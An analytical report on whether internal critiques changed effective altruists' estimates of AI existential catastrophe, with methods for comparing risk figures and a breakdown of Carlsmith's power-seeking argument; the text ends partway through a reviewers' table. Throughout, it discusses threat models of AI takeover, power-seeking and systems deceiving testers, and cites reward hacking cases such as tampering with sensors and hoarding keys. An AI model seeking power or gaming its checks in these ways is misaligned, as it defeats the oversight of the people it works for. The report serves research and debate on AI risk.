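# Did internal critiques change effective altruists' estimates of AI catastrophe?

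## The estimates, the critics and the possible answers

Effective altruism is a social movement and a set of ideas about how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and try to direct resources to whichever offers the largest expected benefit. Some of them work on existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They took up artificial intelligence because they feared that developers would build systems more capable than people, fail to give those systems acceptable goals, and lose control of the future to them.

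AI was at first a modest part of effective altruists' portfolio. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the case for it in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at the movement's London conference (Garfinkel, 2018). He said AI accounted for about 5% of grants from Open Philanthropy, the leading grantmaker in the area. He noted that most community members did not rank AI first in surveys, but he saw momentum behind the cause. He held that how much the community should invest in AI would depend on the strength of the arguments for it.

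Effective altruist donors turn the strength of an argument into a probability because their method of comparing causes requires one. Suppose a grant would remove a thousandth of the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the risk is 10%, the grant lowers it by 0.10 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1%, the same grant lowers it by 1 in 100,000. A donor who puts the risk at 1% should therefore value the grant a tenth as much as a donor who puts it at 10%.

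The same method requires its users to change their numbers when the evidence changes. MacAskill (2018), in *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?*, urged members not to grow attached to their present views, partly because prominent effective altruists had changed their minds on crucial questions before. There is also a defensive reason to be precise. *Critical review of The Precipice*, which challenges one of the best-known sets of estimates, notes that people have long predicted the end of the world and have a poor record. Anyone who makes another such prediction needs plausible evidence, and exaggeration damages the whole field's credibility.

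Four estimators matter most in this report. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, examined a six-premise argument for the risk in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated it at roughly 5% by 2070. He raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published a figure of 15% in 2022 for catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its views. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work associated with the movement and since renamed Coefficient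 Giving, commissioned Carlsmith's work and ran its own essay contest in 2023. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his announcement of the work, Carlsmith presented his estimate as a personal and unstable view, not the foundation's.

These are estimates of different things. Ord's horizon, the date by which the event must occur to count, is a century away, and Carlsmith's is 2070. The Future Fund's 15% is a conditional estimate, meaning it applies only if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, arrives first.

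### Which critiques count

Many people have called such estimates too high, but most of them were unlikely to influence effective altruists, so this report considers only internal critiques. An internal critique is a public argument that estimates overstate the risk, made by someone who works in or writes for the effective altruism community, or whose opinion its funders solicited. It must have a public date, so that estimates from before and after it can be compared. It must also address the probability of catastrophe, which excludes complaints about the movement's culture or its donors.

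Counting only internal critics excludes some famous sceptics, who, as members of the community noticed early, were not engaging with the arguments in detail. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response to the 2018 talk, complains that "We have no good critics". The complaint referred to machine learning scientists such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who found the arguments so plainly wrong that they did not think a detailed rebuttal worth their time. Critics inside the movement did write detailed rebuttals, and the people who publish estimates read them.

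Open Philanthropy also sought out disagreement before it offered prizes for it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published reviews of his draft that the foundation had solicited, including ones by Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad. Some of the invited reviewers suggested that the risk was higher than Carlsmith had estimated. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the 5% figure "much too low". *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, objects that Carlsmith's way of breaking up the question may bias everyone who uses it toward low answers. These objections are not critiques in the relevant sense, but they reached the same readers as the sceptical ones, so any explanation of why an estimate changed has to allow for both.

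In his talk, Garfinkel observed that the published case for an AI catastrophe rested mostly on Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence (2014) and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that most of this work came before the rise of deep learning. In the standard scenario, a single system leaps far ahead of all others and then receives a simple goal from its makers. He pointed out that machine learning runs roughly in the reverse order, with developers supplying goals or feedback first and capability growing under that direction. He expanded on these doubts in an interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In a note on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he wrote as bgarfinkel that the community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to humanity may reasonably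 start with a probability near 10%, so an estimate of that size can come from a lack of analysis as easily as from analysis.

Among later critics, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to estimates such as 80% by 2070 in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He argued that people had searched harder for arguments for the risk than against it, and had spread the arguments for it more widely. He also argued that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts should leave more uncertainty than such figures allow. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 and 2024 that developers can inspect and shape neural networks far more thoroughly than anyone can shape a human mind. A physicist who posts as titotal has argued that early AGI would be too flawed and too divided to conquer anything. Open Philanthropy's contest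 also drew sceptical essays.

| Date | Critic | Claim | Number it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (talk), July 2020 (interview) | Garfinkel; Lempel and colleagues | The published arguments are not decisive and fit modern machine learning badly | None in the talk |
| 2020 | *Critical review of The Precipice* | Ord's estimates lack sufficient evidence | Below Ord's one in ten |
| December 2021 | Reviewers of Carlsmith | Objections to single premises of his argument | Varies by reviewer, from far below 5% to far above it |
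| August to October 2022 | Katja Grace | The standard case has gaps at every step | None; the risk is a reasonable concern, but not overwhelmingly likely |
| From 2022 | Thorstad's blog | Leading effective altruists exaggerate several existential risks | Much lower than Carlsmith's 5% |
| 2023 | Sempere | Selection of arguments and weak concepts inflate high estimates | Well short of near-certainty |
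| 2023 | Essays in Open Philanthropy's contest | Various, on when AGI arrives and how dangerous it would be | Varies by essay |
| 2023–24 | Belrose and Pope | AI systems are easier to control than people | About 1% |
| 2023–25 | titotal | Early AGI would be too flawed to take over, and forecasts of its arrival rest on weak models | A low one |
| June 2026 | Thorstad's paper on instrumental convergence | The argument from power-seeking needs a premise that nobody has established | No figure follows |

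Grace's post is dated 31 August 2022, but the archive of AI Impacts (2022), the research group that published it, lists it under October. The first detailed reply, on 19 October, treated the post as recent, so October is the safer date for when most readers could have responded to it.

Few of the critics attached a number to their argument, and two of the best-known, Grace and Sempere, were arguing against people who think catastrophe is close to certain. Ord, who put the risk at one in ten, and Carlsmith, who put it at 5%, could accept most of what Grace and Sempere wrote without lowering their estimates.

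### Grace on the gaps in the standard case

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the case she had heard in many conversations. That case has three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Second, if they are, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, they will be able to take control of the future from humans. Grace then listed gaps in this reasoning and, for most of them, described how the world might look if the gap mattered.

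Grace's objection to the first step depends on what "goal-directed" means. An agent that always does whatever maximises a fixed measure of value has a reason to control every resource in reach, because any resource might help. But a system can reliably bring about an outcome without doing this. Grace imagined a house-tidying machine made of a vast number of "if X then Y" reflexes, which gets the house tidy and never looks for strange new ways to do it. She called such systems weak pseudo-agents. Businesses want systems that get things done, but if all-out maximisers tend to damage their users' other interests, businesses have a reason not to build them. Nobody has shown that the economic pressure toward goal-directedness extends to this dangerous kind.

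On the second step, Grace asked how close an AI system's values must be to human ones. She argued that some distance is tolerable, because people's values differ and a future run on another person's values need not be a disaster. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, so a future that left out a single component, such as boredom, could be worthless. Grace replied that a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. In her view, people drop whole components when they write values down from memory, while systems that learn from examples make smaller mistakes.

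She disputed the third step by arguing that humans owe their power mostly to accumulated knowledge and cooperation, and only slightly to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A machine somewhat cleverer than any one person is still far weaker than a society. She also restated the whole case with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and found that most of it still applied, although few people think corporations will end humanity. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

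The best reply came within weeks. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein revised the case in ways that closed several of the gaps. They argued that developers will not stop at "somewhat superhuman" systems but will keep building more capable ones until some can disempower humanity, so the weakness of early systems is little evidence of safety. Reflex machines may be able to tidy a house, they said, but a system that achieves something no human can yet do must by definition find new ways to do it, and many of those involve gaining resources or manipulating people. They also argued that small errors in an AI system's values do little harm if its judgement is slightly off everywhere, but are dangerous if its judgement is right in ordinary cases and wildly wrong in a few. It might, for example, learn to score highly by tampering with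 the sensors people use to check its work. Training on human approval encourages this second kind of error, because people approve of what looks good to them.

This reply makes a strong case about AI's values but a weaker one about its power. It treats the threshold for takeover as one that AI will eventually cross, but human defences would improve in the meantime, partly with help from other AI systems. When a commenter raised this, one of the two authors agreed that their response hadn't addressed it well. They also raised the important question of whether developers can keep finding and fixing faults as systems grow, or whether that process will suddenly fail at some level of capability. A reader who expects the process to keep working has good reason to lower a high estimate, but neither text gives grounds for choosing between 5% and 15%.

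### Thorstad on how the case for high risk is built

David Thorstad teaches at Vanderbilt University and is affiliated with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, according to *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview with him on Bio(un)ethical. In *New blog*, the post announcing his site, he described a series titled "Exaggerating the risks", whose premise is that existential risks are substantially lower than many leading effective altruists believe. The series begins with climate change, where he could compare Ord's discussion with a more detailed report, before turning to harder cases such as AI. In a parallel series, he examines whether reducing the risk would be as valuable as its advocates think. That series is not on the list because it concerns the value of the work rather than the probability of catastrophe.

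The fullest recent statement of his case on AI is Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so that agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to get what they want.
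- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but most of the argument supports only Goal Realization. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, one has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the end of human control to achieve their goals.

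Advocates try to fill this gap by appealing to misalignment. They argue that developers will deploy systems with the wrong goals, and that these systems will lack the scruples that restrain people. Thorstad replies that the term is too broad, since a system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned but harmless. The argument needs a system that gives drastically too little weight to human disempowerment, and the usual evidence does not establish that. It comes from simple systems in narrow settings, such as an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head, and another that was trained to open chests with keys and hoarded the keys. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model that he called far from the best available, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for the right moral reasons.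 He also doubts the mathematical results known as power-seeking theorems, which he had discussed earlier in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The one he examines most closely is meant to show that most reward functions favour keeping options open, and he denies that this amounts to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

The strongest reply concerns what an agent would risk or give up by seeking power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats instrumental convergence as a trade-off that depends on the agent's motives, its chances of success and its alternatives. If a system could take over easily and in many ways, a weak reason to do so might be enough, and only a firm scruple would stop it. The bank robber's restraint is weaker evidence about that case, because people are seldom in a position to seize the world easily. But the post also concedes much of Thorstad's point, that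 classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy, and that the trade-offs become much more complicated without it.

Thorstad's test of GPT-4o is the weakest part of his case. Jenner and Treutlein had already observed that a system may know it is not doing what people want; the difficulty is getting it to act on that knowledge. A sensible answer in a chat shows that the system has the knowledge, but tells us much less about how a more capable system would act over a long task with real stakes. Thorstad's distinction between the three claims still holds, and it removes a reason for confidence in a high estimate. How far the estimate should then fall depends on how easy takeover would be and how reliably training instils scruples, and his argument settles neither question.

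### Four possible answers

If the critiques worked, estimates should have fallen after the critiques were published. The best evidence would be a person who gave a figure, read a critique, gave a lower figure for the same question and horizon, and named the argument responsible. The fall should be steepest among people who began near certainty, since Grace and Sempere wrote against their view, and readers of the critiques should have lowered their estimates more than members who never saw them. There is testimony that arguments can shift views in the community. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that a 2018 post by the safety researcher Paul Christiano seemed to have done so by arguing against a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in AI capability. That is one participant's memory, and it concerns views on the speed of AI development, not estimates of catastrophe.

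A critique can also succeed without changing anyone's estimate, so a record of estimates would not show its effect. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest keep changing. For example, critics might persuade someone to replace the sudden-leap scenario with a gradual loss of control, but that person might still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, as before.

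Estimates may instead have risen despite the critics. To count this as movement away from the critics rather than a coincidence, we would need the people who revised upwards to say that they examined the objections and found them weak, or that the replies persuaded them. Such a revision would not be irrational, since a funder that offers money for a refutation and receives no convincing one has gained some evidence for its original view. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to more than 10% in the period in which he collected his reviews, which fits this explanation. But one of his reviewers, Soares, was himself alarmed about AI, so the rise alone cannot show whether Carlsmith changed his estimate because a sceptic failed to persuade him, because Soares succeeded, or for an unrelated reason.

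The most obvious cause unrelated to the critiques is news of AI progress, such as new models, benchmark results and incidents. If this news drove the estimates, they should have changed around major releases rather than major critiques, and they should have changed similarly among people who had read the critics and people who hadn't. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is roughly the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given AGI. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 10%, and new models raise their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 from 50% to 90%. Their overall estimate rises from 5% to 9%, even though they think AGI is no more dangerous than before. News of faster progress should therefore raise estimates of catastrophe by a given date but barely change estimates conditional on AGI. Progress can also support the critics' case,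 as when Grace drew on image generators and Thorstad on a chatbot's manners, so arguments can't always be clearly separated from the news behind them.

The last possible answer is that the available evidence can't settle the question. In that case, few people will have answered the same question twice, surveys will have reached different respondents each time, and those who changed their estimates will have given no reasons or several at once. This is likely for 2022 and 2023, the busiest period, because critiques and major AI releases came close together. Grace's post, the start of Thorstad's blog and Sempere's essay all date from those years, as do the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If a survey taken in 2021 and repeated in 2024 showed a change, any of these could have contributed to it.

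## How to make two risk estimates comparable

Two estimates of AI risk can differ because someone changed their mind or because the estimates answer different questions. To tell which, a reader can record five things about each estimate: the event it covers, its time horizon, any condition it depends on, who gave it, and how that person or a survey's organisers rounded or averaged it. The event comes first because a reader can often use arithmetic to adjust for a different horizon or condition, but can rarely use it to convert an estimate of one event into an estimate of another.

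### The event

Ord's one in ten is his estimate for existential catastrophe, not for human extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview from the year his book came out, he said it wasn't clear that an AI system that went badly wrong would want to kill everyone. It might keep people alive because they interested it, and humanity would still have lost control of its future. If he had later given 5% for extinction, that would have been consistent with his one in ten.

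One person's estimates on a single day can differ widely depending on the event being estimated. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out several probabilities from Christiano, a safety researcher: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. Takeover accounted for only 11 points of the 20%, and causes such as more destructive wars accounted for the rest. If a newspaper quoted the 46% one year and the 20% the next, Christiano would seem to have become much less worried, even if his estimates had not changed.

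Even a familiar label can leave it unclear which events an estimate covers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) pointed out that Ord's table has one entry for "unaligned artificial intelligence" and no other entry for AI. The entry clearly covers systems that seize power for their own goals, but it is unclear whether it covers systems that obey a malicious owner or that upset the balance between nuclear powers while working as intended. Someone who estimates the risk using a narrow reading of the entry and later answers a survey question about all catastrophes from AI should give a higher number the second time.

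### The horizon

The simplest way to put Carlsmith's 2021 figure of 5% by 2070 and Ord's 10% over a hundred years on the same horizon is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)ⁿ. Carlsmith's figure implies a 95% chance of getting through 49 years, so h is about 0.1%. Over a hundred years the risk becomes

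1 − 0.95^(100/49) ≈ 9.9%.

On this assumption, Carlsmith's and Ord's estimates nearly agree, so the drop from 10% in 2020 to 5% in 2021 is not a sign of growing scepticism.

A constant yearly risk is a poor model for AI, however. It suits hazards like asteroid impact, where the risk barely changes from year to year. An AI takeover requires systems that don't yet exist, so the risk should start close to zero and rise as such systems approach. It may fall again if people build them and keep control. Forecasters do think about it this way. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters (people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% by 2100 but only 0.01% by 2030, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A constant yearly risk that reached 2.13% by 2100 would already have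 reached about 0.2% by 2030, about twenty times their estimate. The same forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, a hundredth of their figure for catastrophe by that year, so a comparison that ignored differences in both event and date could be off by a factor of thousands.

The period an estimate covers can also change as time passes. "By 2070" covered 49 years in 2021 and covers 44 in 2026. If the annual risk is constant, someone whose view of the danger hadn't changed would have lowered 5% to about 4.5%, so repeating 5% would mean they had become slightly more worried. "This century" also gets shorter each year, but "the next hundred years" stays the same length because its end date moves. Ord's table uses "the next hundred years", but he switched between the two phrases in the 80,000 Hours interview, and they differ by about twenty years.

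### The condition

The multiplication that shows how news of AI progress can raise an estimate also converts conditional estimates into unconditional ones:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI).

The probability of AGI and the probability of catastrophe given AGI must cover the same period as the overall estimate. Ord split his estimate into these two parts when 80,000 Hours interviewed him. He gave about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that, if they do, humanity stays in charge of its future. The chance of catastrophe given AGI is therefore 20%, and 0.5 × 0.2 gives his overall estimate of one in ten. He based the 50% partly on his knowledge of the field and partly on surveys of AI experts and the public.

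The Future Fund's 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so it should be compared with Ord's conditional 20% rather than his published 10%. On that comparison, the Fund in 2022 was somewhat less worried than Ord had been in 2020, whereas comparing it with the 10% would suggest that the Fund was more worried. Turning the 15% into an unconditional estimate requires the Fund's own probability for AGI by 2070, because using someone else's would produce an estimate that nobody held. If the Fund's probability were 50%, the result would be 7.5%, and if it were 80%, the result would be 12%.

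Carlsmith's report allows a similar conversion. He gave 65% to the first of his six premises, that it becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and understand how power works. His premises multiply to 5.1%, so dividing by 0.65 gives about 7.9% for catastrophe by 2070 if such systems become feasible by then. He defines these systems differently from the Future Fund's AGI, so 7.9% and 15% are only roughly comparable, but they are more comparable than 5% and 15%.

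The split also shows how far news about timelines alone could raise an estimate. If Ord became certain that AGI would arrive this century and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise from 10% to 20%. The equivalent limit for Carlsmith is 7.9%, so his later figure of more than 10% probably reflects more than a belief that advanced AI was coming sooner. The limit isn't strict, because earlier arrival would also leave more years before 2070 in which things could go wrong.

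A remark about timelines is not a new estimate of risk. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026), Ord said he thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He could think this and still assign either a high or a low probability to AGI within a century, and the remark doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AGI would be.

The same method is a better way to change time horizons than assuming a constant yearly risk. To extend Carlsmith's estimate to a century, one would raise the 65% to his probability that such systems become feasible within a hundred years. Even at 100%, the result would be about 7.9%, plus some risk from systems built before 2070 that cause a catastrophe afterwards. Carlsmith said that a later date would raise his numbers, but not by how much. Since the two methods give roughly 8% and 10%, the gap between his 5% and Ord's 10% is weak evidence that they disagree.

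Some conditions are easy to miss. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* already allow for people starting to take the risks seriously. Someone who expects safety work to halve the danger could give 10% for a world without that work and 5% for the world they expect. Conditions can make a large difference. In the XPT, superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 when asked to assume that AGI or a similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

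### Who is answering

A survey's average can change because different people answered (a composition effect), so two averages show a change of mind only if the respondents are the same or closely similar. One person can also report different kinds of estimate. MichaelA separated his "independent impressions", the views he would hold without deferring to anyone, from the views he held after giving weight to Ord, who had studied the subject for longer. If someone reports an independent impression one year and a view that defers to others the next, the number may change even though their assessment of the arguments hasn't.

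One person's estimate can also vary from day to day. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate ranged from about 1% to about 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Few estimators have published how much their own estimates vary, and there is little reason to think the others are steadier. If one person gives two estimates that differ by a factor of two, the difference could therefore be noise unless they say their view has changed.

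### The size of a change

Percentage points are a bad measure of how far someone has moved. A fall from 10% to 1% is nine points and a fall from 59% to 50% is also nine, but the first takes far stronger evidence. Odds show the difference. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)).

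When someone updates on evidence by Bayes' rule, they multiply their odds by a factor that reflects the strength of the evidence. On the log-odds scale, this multiplication becomes addition, so evidence of a given strength moves everyone the same distance, whatever their starting estimate.

| Change | Odds before | Odds after | Effect on the odds | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 9 | multiplied by 2.1 | +0.75 |
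| 10% to 1% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 99 | divided by 11 | −2.40 |
| 59% to 50% | 1.44 to 1 | 1 to 1 | divided by 1.44 | −0.36 |

A critique that divided every reader's odds by four would move a reader at 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 percentage points, and a reader at 5% to 1.3%, a drop of less than four. Measured in points, the critique would seem to have worked mainly on the first reader, though both estimates fell by the same amount in log-odds. A claim that people with high estimates responded more strongly to the critics therefore needs to hold in log-odds.

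Ord told 80,000 Hours that 10% was "not all that different" from 2%, because the estimates depend so much on judgement that modest evidence could move someone by a factor of five. He added that both figures called for much the same action. If he is right, an argument that cut someone's estimate from 10% to 2% need not have been very strong, and the change might have had little effect on what they did with their money.

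### Rounding and lower bounds

Ord wrote that his estimates show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so his one in ten stands for anything from about 3% to 30%. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggested that the factor of three could come from rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, where the rounding boundaries lie a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to either side. This doesn't fit the whole table, because Ord gave one in 30 and one in 50 for other risks. But someone who rounded this way could move from 5% to 10%, or from 25% to 5%, and still report one in ten. An unchanged "one in ten" is therefore poor evidence that the critics had no effect.

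Rounding can also exaggerate a change. Someone whose estimate rose from 3% to 3.5% would cross a rounding boundary and report one in ten instead of one in a hundred, an apparent tenfold rise.

It is also hard to tell how much an estimate changed when the new one is given only as a lower bound. Carlsmith's revised figure was "more than 10%", which is consistent with both 11% and 40%. If he started at 5%, his odds rose by a factor of at least 2.1, and by almost 13 if his new estimate was 40%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that people who see only a lower bound don't learn the actual estimate, and that they anchor on the lowest number in the author's range.

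Carlsmith's original 5% was also a kind of lower bound, because a power-seeking AI system could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. If a later estimate of his covered every route to a power-seeking catastrophe, it should be compared with 6% or 7% rather than 5%.

### Ways of averaging

Surveys and tournaments report one number for many people, and the choice of average can affect that number more than any change in the respondents' views. If five people put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 15.6% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds, found by averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability, is 6.6%. If a survey reported the mean one year and the median the next, the risk would appear to have fallen by two thirds even though all five people gave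 the same answers both times.

The averages also react to different people changing their minds:

| What happens | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five answers | 15.6% | 5% | 6.6% |
| The 60% answer falls to 20% | 7.6% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Instead, the 1% answer falls to 0.01% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |

The mean depends heavily on the most alarmed respondent, and the geometric mean of odds depends heavily on the most confident sceptic. The median does not reflect how extreme either estimate is. If critics persuaded only people who were nearly certain of catastrophe, a survey's mean could halve while its median stayed the same.

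Forecasters disagree about which average is best. Many favour the geometric mean of odds, which has done well on questions whose answers are now known. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against it using an example of two experts, one at 10% and the other at 1%, whose geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If a reader thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is the plain mean, 5.5%. The plain mean also suits a donor estimating the expected benefit of a grant. To detect a change of mind, using the same average at both dates matters more than which average is used, and individual answers from the same people are better than any average.

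### A checklist for before-and-after pairs

A pair that fails one of these checks may still show the direction of a change, but it shouldn't be used to measure its size.

1. Do both figures cover the same event? If one is for extinction and the other for existential catastrophe, the pair is unusable unless the estimator gave figures for both.
2. Do they share a horizon? If not, convert with the estimator's own forecast of when AGI will arrive, and use constant yearly risk only as a rough check.
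3. Do they share a condition? If only one assumes AGI, the conversion needs the same estimator's probability of AGI from the same time.
4. Did the same person or the same respondents give both, and were they reporting the same kind of view?
5. Is either figure rounded, or only a lower bound? If so, work out the smallest and largest change that would fit.
6. For a group, do both figures use the same kind of average?
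7. Is the shift in log-odds larger than the estimator's ordinary variation from day to day?
8. Did the estimator form the first view before the critique appeared and the second after reading it? Publication dates can mislead here, since people often publish a figure months after settling on it.

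## Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

The effect of criticism is easier to study in Carlsmith's estimate than in most others. He published the steps behind his 5% estimate in April 2021, later published other people's objections to them, and by May 2022 had raised the estimate.

### The six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for three properties. They have *advanced* capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They *plan*, using a model of the world to choose actions that further their objectives. And they are *strategically* aware, meaning their models represent fairly accurately what they would gain from getting and keeping power over people. A chess program plans its moves but has no model of the people who could switch it off, so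 it would not count. Carlsmith needs the third property because a system that doesn't understand power has no reason to seek it as a means to something else.

Each premise concerns the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
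| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
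| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion. He invited readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. He gave the second premise 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many of the tasks people want done. The other 20% is for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do that work instead.

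The third premise sets a fairly modest standard of safety. A system meets it by not seeking power in the situations it encounters, even if it would in situations that never arise. Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build with anything like current methods, because developers select for measurable behaviour and don't directly control the objectives behind it. The modest standard might be much easier to meet, since developers can restrict what a system can do and where it operates. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults unless the system was deceiving its testers.

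A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected less responsible developers to pressure the rest. He gave humanity slightly better than even odds of regaining control after a trillion-dollar failure. He assigned the last premise 95%, leaving 5% for the possibility that a future run by AI systems would be good.

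### The rise above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen since April 2021 to above 10%. He did not explain the increase there. The note came six months before ChatGPT and ten months before GPT-4, so their public releases can't explain the increase, though earlier progress in AI might.

News of faster progress bears most directly on the first two premises. If such news had made Carlsmith certain of both and changed nothing else, his estimate would have become

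1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

So to get past 10% by multiplying, Carlsmith must have raised his probability for at least one of the premises about alignment and its failure, unless his new figure included two percentage points for catastrophes outside the premises, the most he had allowed in 2021. In that case, raising the first two premises to about 90% each would just be enough. Progress could also have affected the later premises indirectly. Carlsmith remarked that fifty years is a long time to learn to control an AI system's objectives, and anyone who comes to expect APS systems within fifteen years should count on less of that learning. The arithmetic therefore rules out only the simplest explanation, in which AI arrives sooner but is no more dangerous than before.

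In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2022) said that he had raised his numbers "especially for premises two through five" but had not pinned down new ones. That list omits premise one, his forecast of when APS systems become feasible. No single premise needed to change dramatically. If he had moved premises two to five to 90%, 50%, 75% and 50%, and left the other two alone, the product would have been 10.4%. These four values are only an illustration, since he gave no breakdown. To reach about 10% by changing only premise three or only premise five, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%.

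Carlsmith did not say what had prompted the change when he announced it. The best clue is his exchange with Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. If so, warnings on that scale would be rare, and once premise four had come true, premise five would usually follow. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had "been thinking for a bit about revising" premise five for this reason. Soares also pointed out that even COVID-19 had not led governments to ban risky research on viruses, which Carlsmith found fairly compelling. But Carlsmith thought an AI disaster that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination.

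This exchange was public by December 2021, when the Alignment Newsletter summarised Soares's comments. By then, an argument for a higher estimate had led Carlsmith to consider raising the probability of one premise, which was among those he later said he had raised. He had been considering the change "for a bit", so Soares may only have reinforced a view that Carlsmith was already reaching.

### What the reviewers thought

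Carlsmith published a summary of the reviews that Open Philanthropy had solicited, with each reviewer's probability of catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Probability by 2070 | A main objection or suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | The argument that AI systems would seek power needs more support |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | Below 0.001% | The framing neglects links between misalignment and human misuse |
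| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Selecting for systems that don't seek power may be easy in practice |
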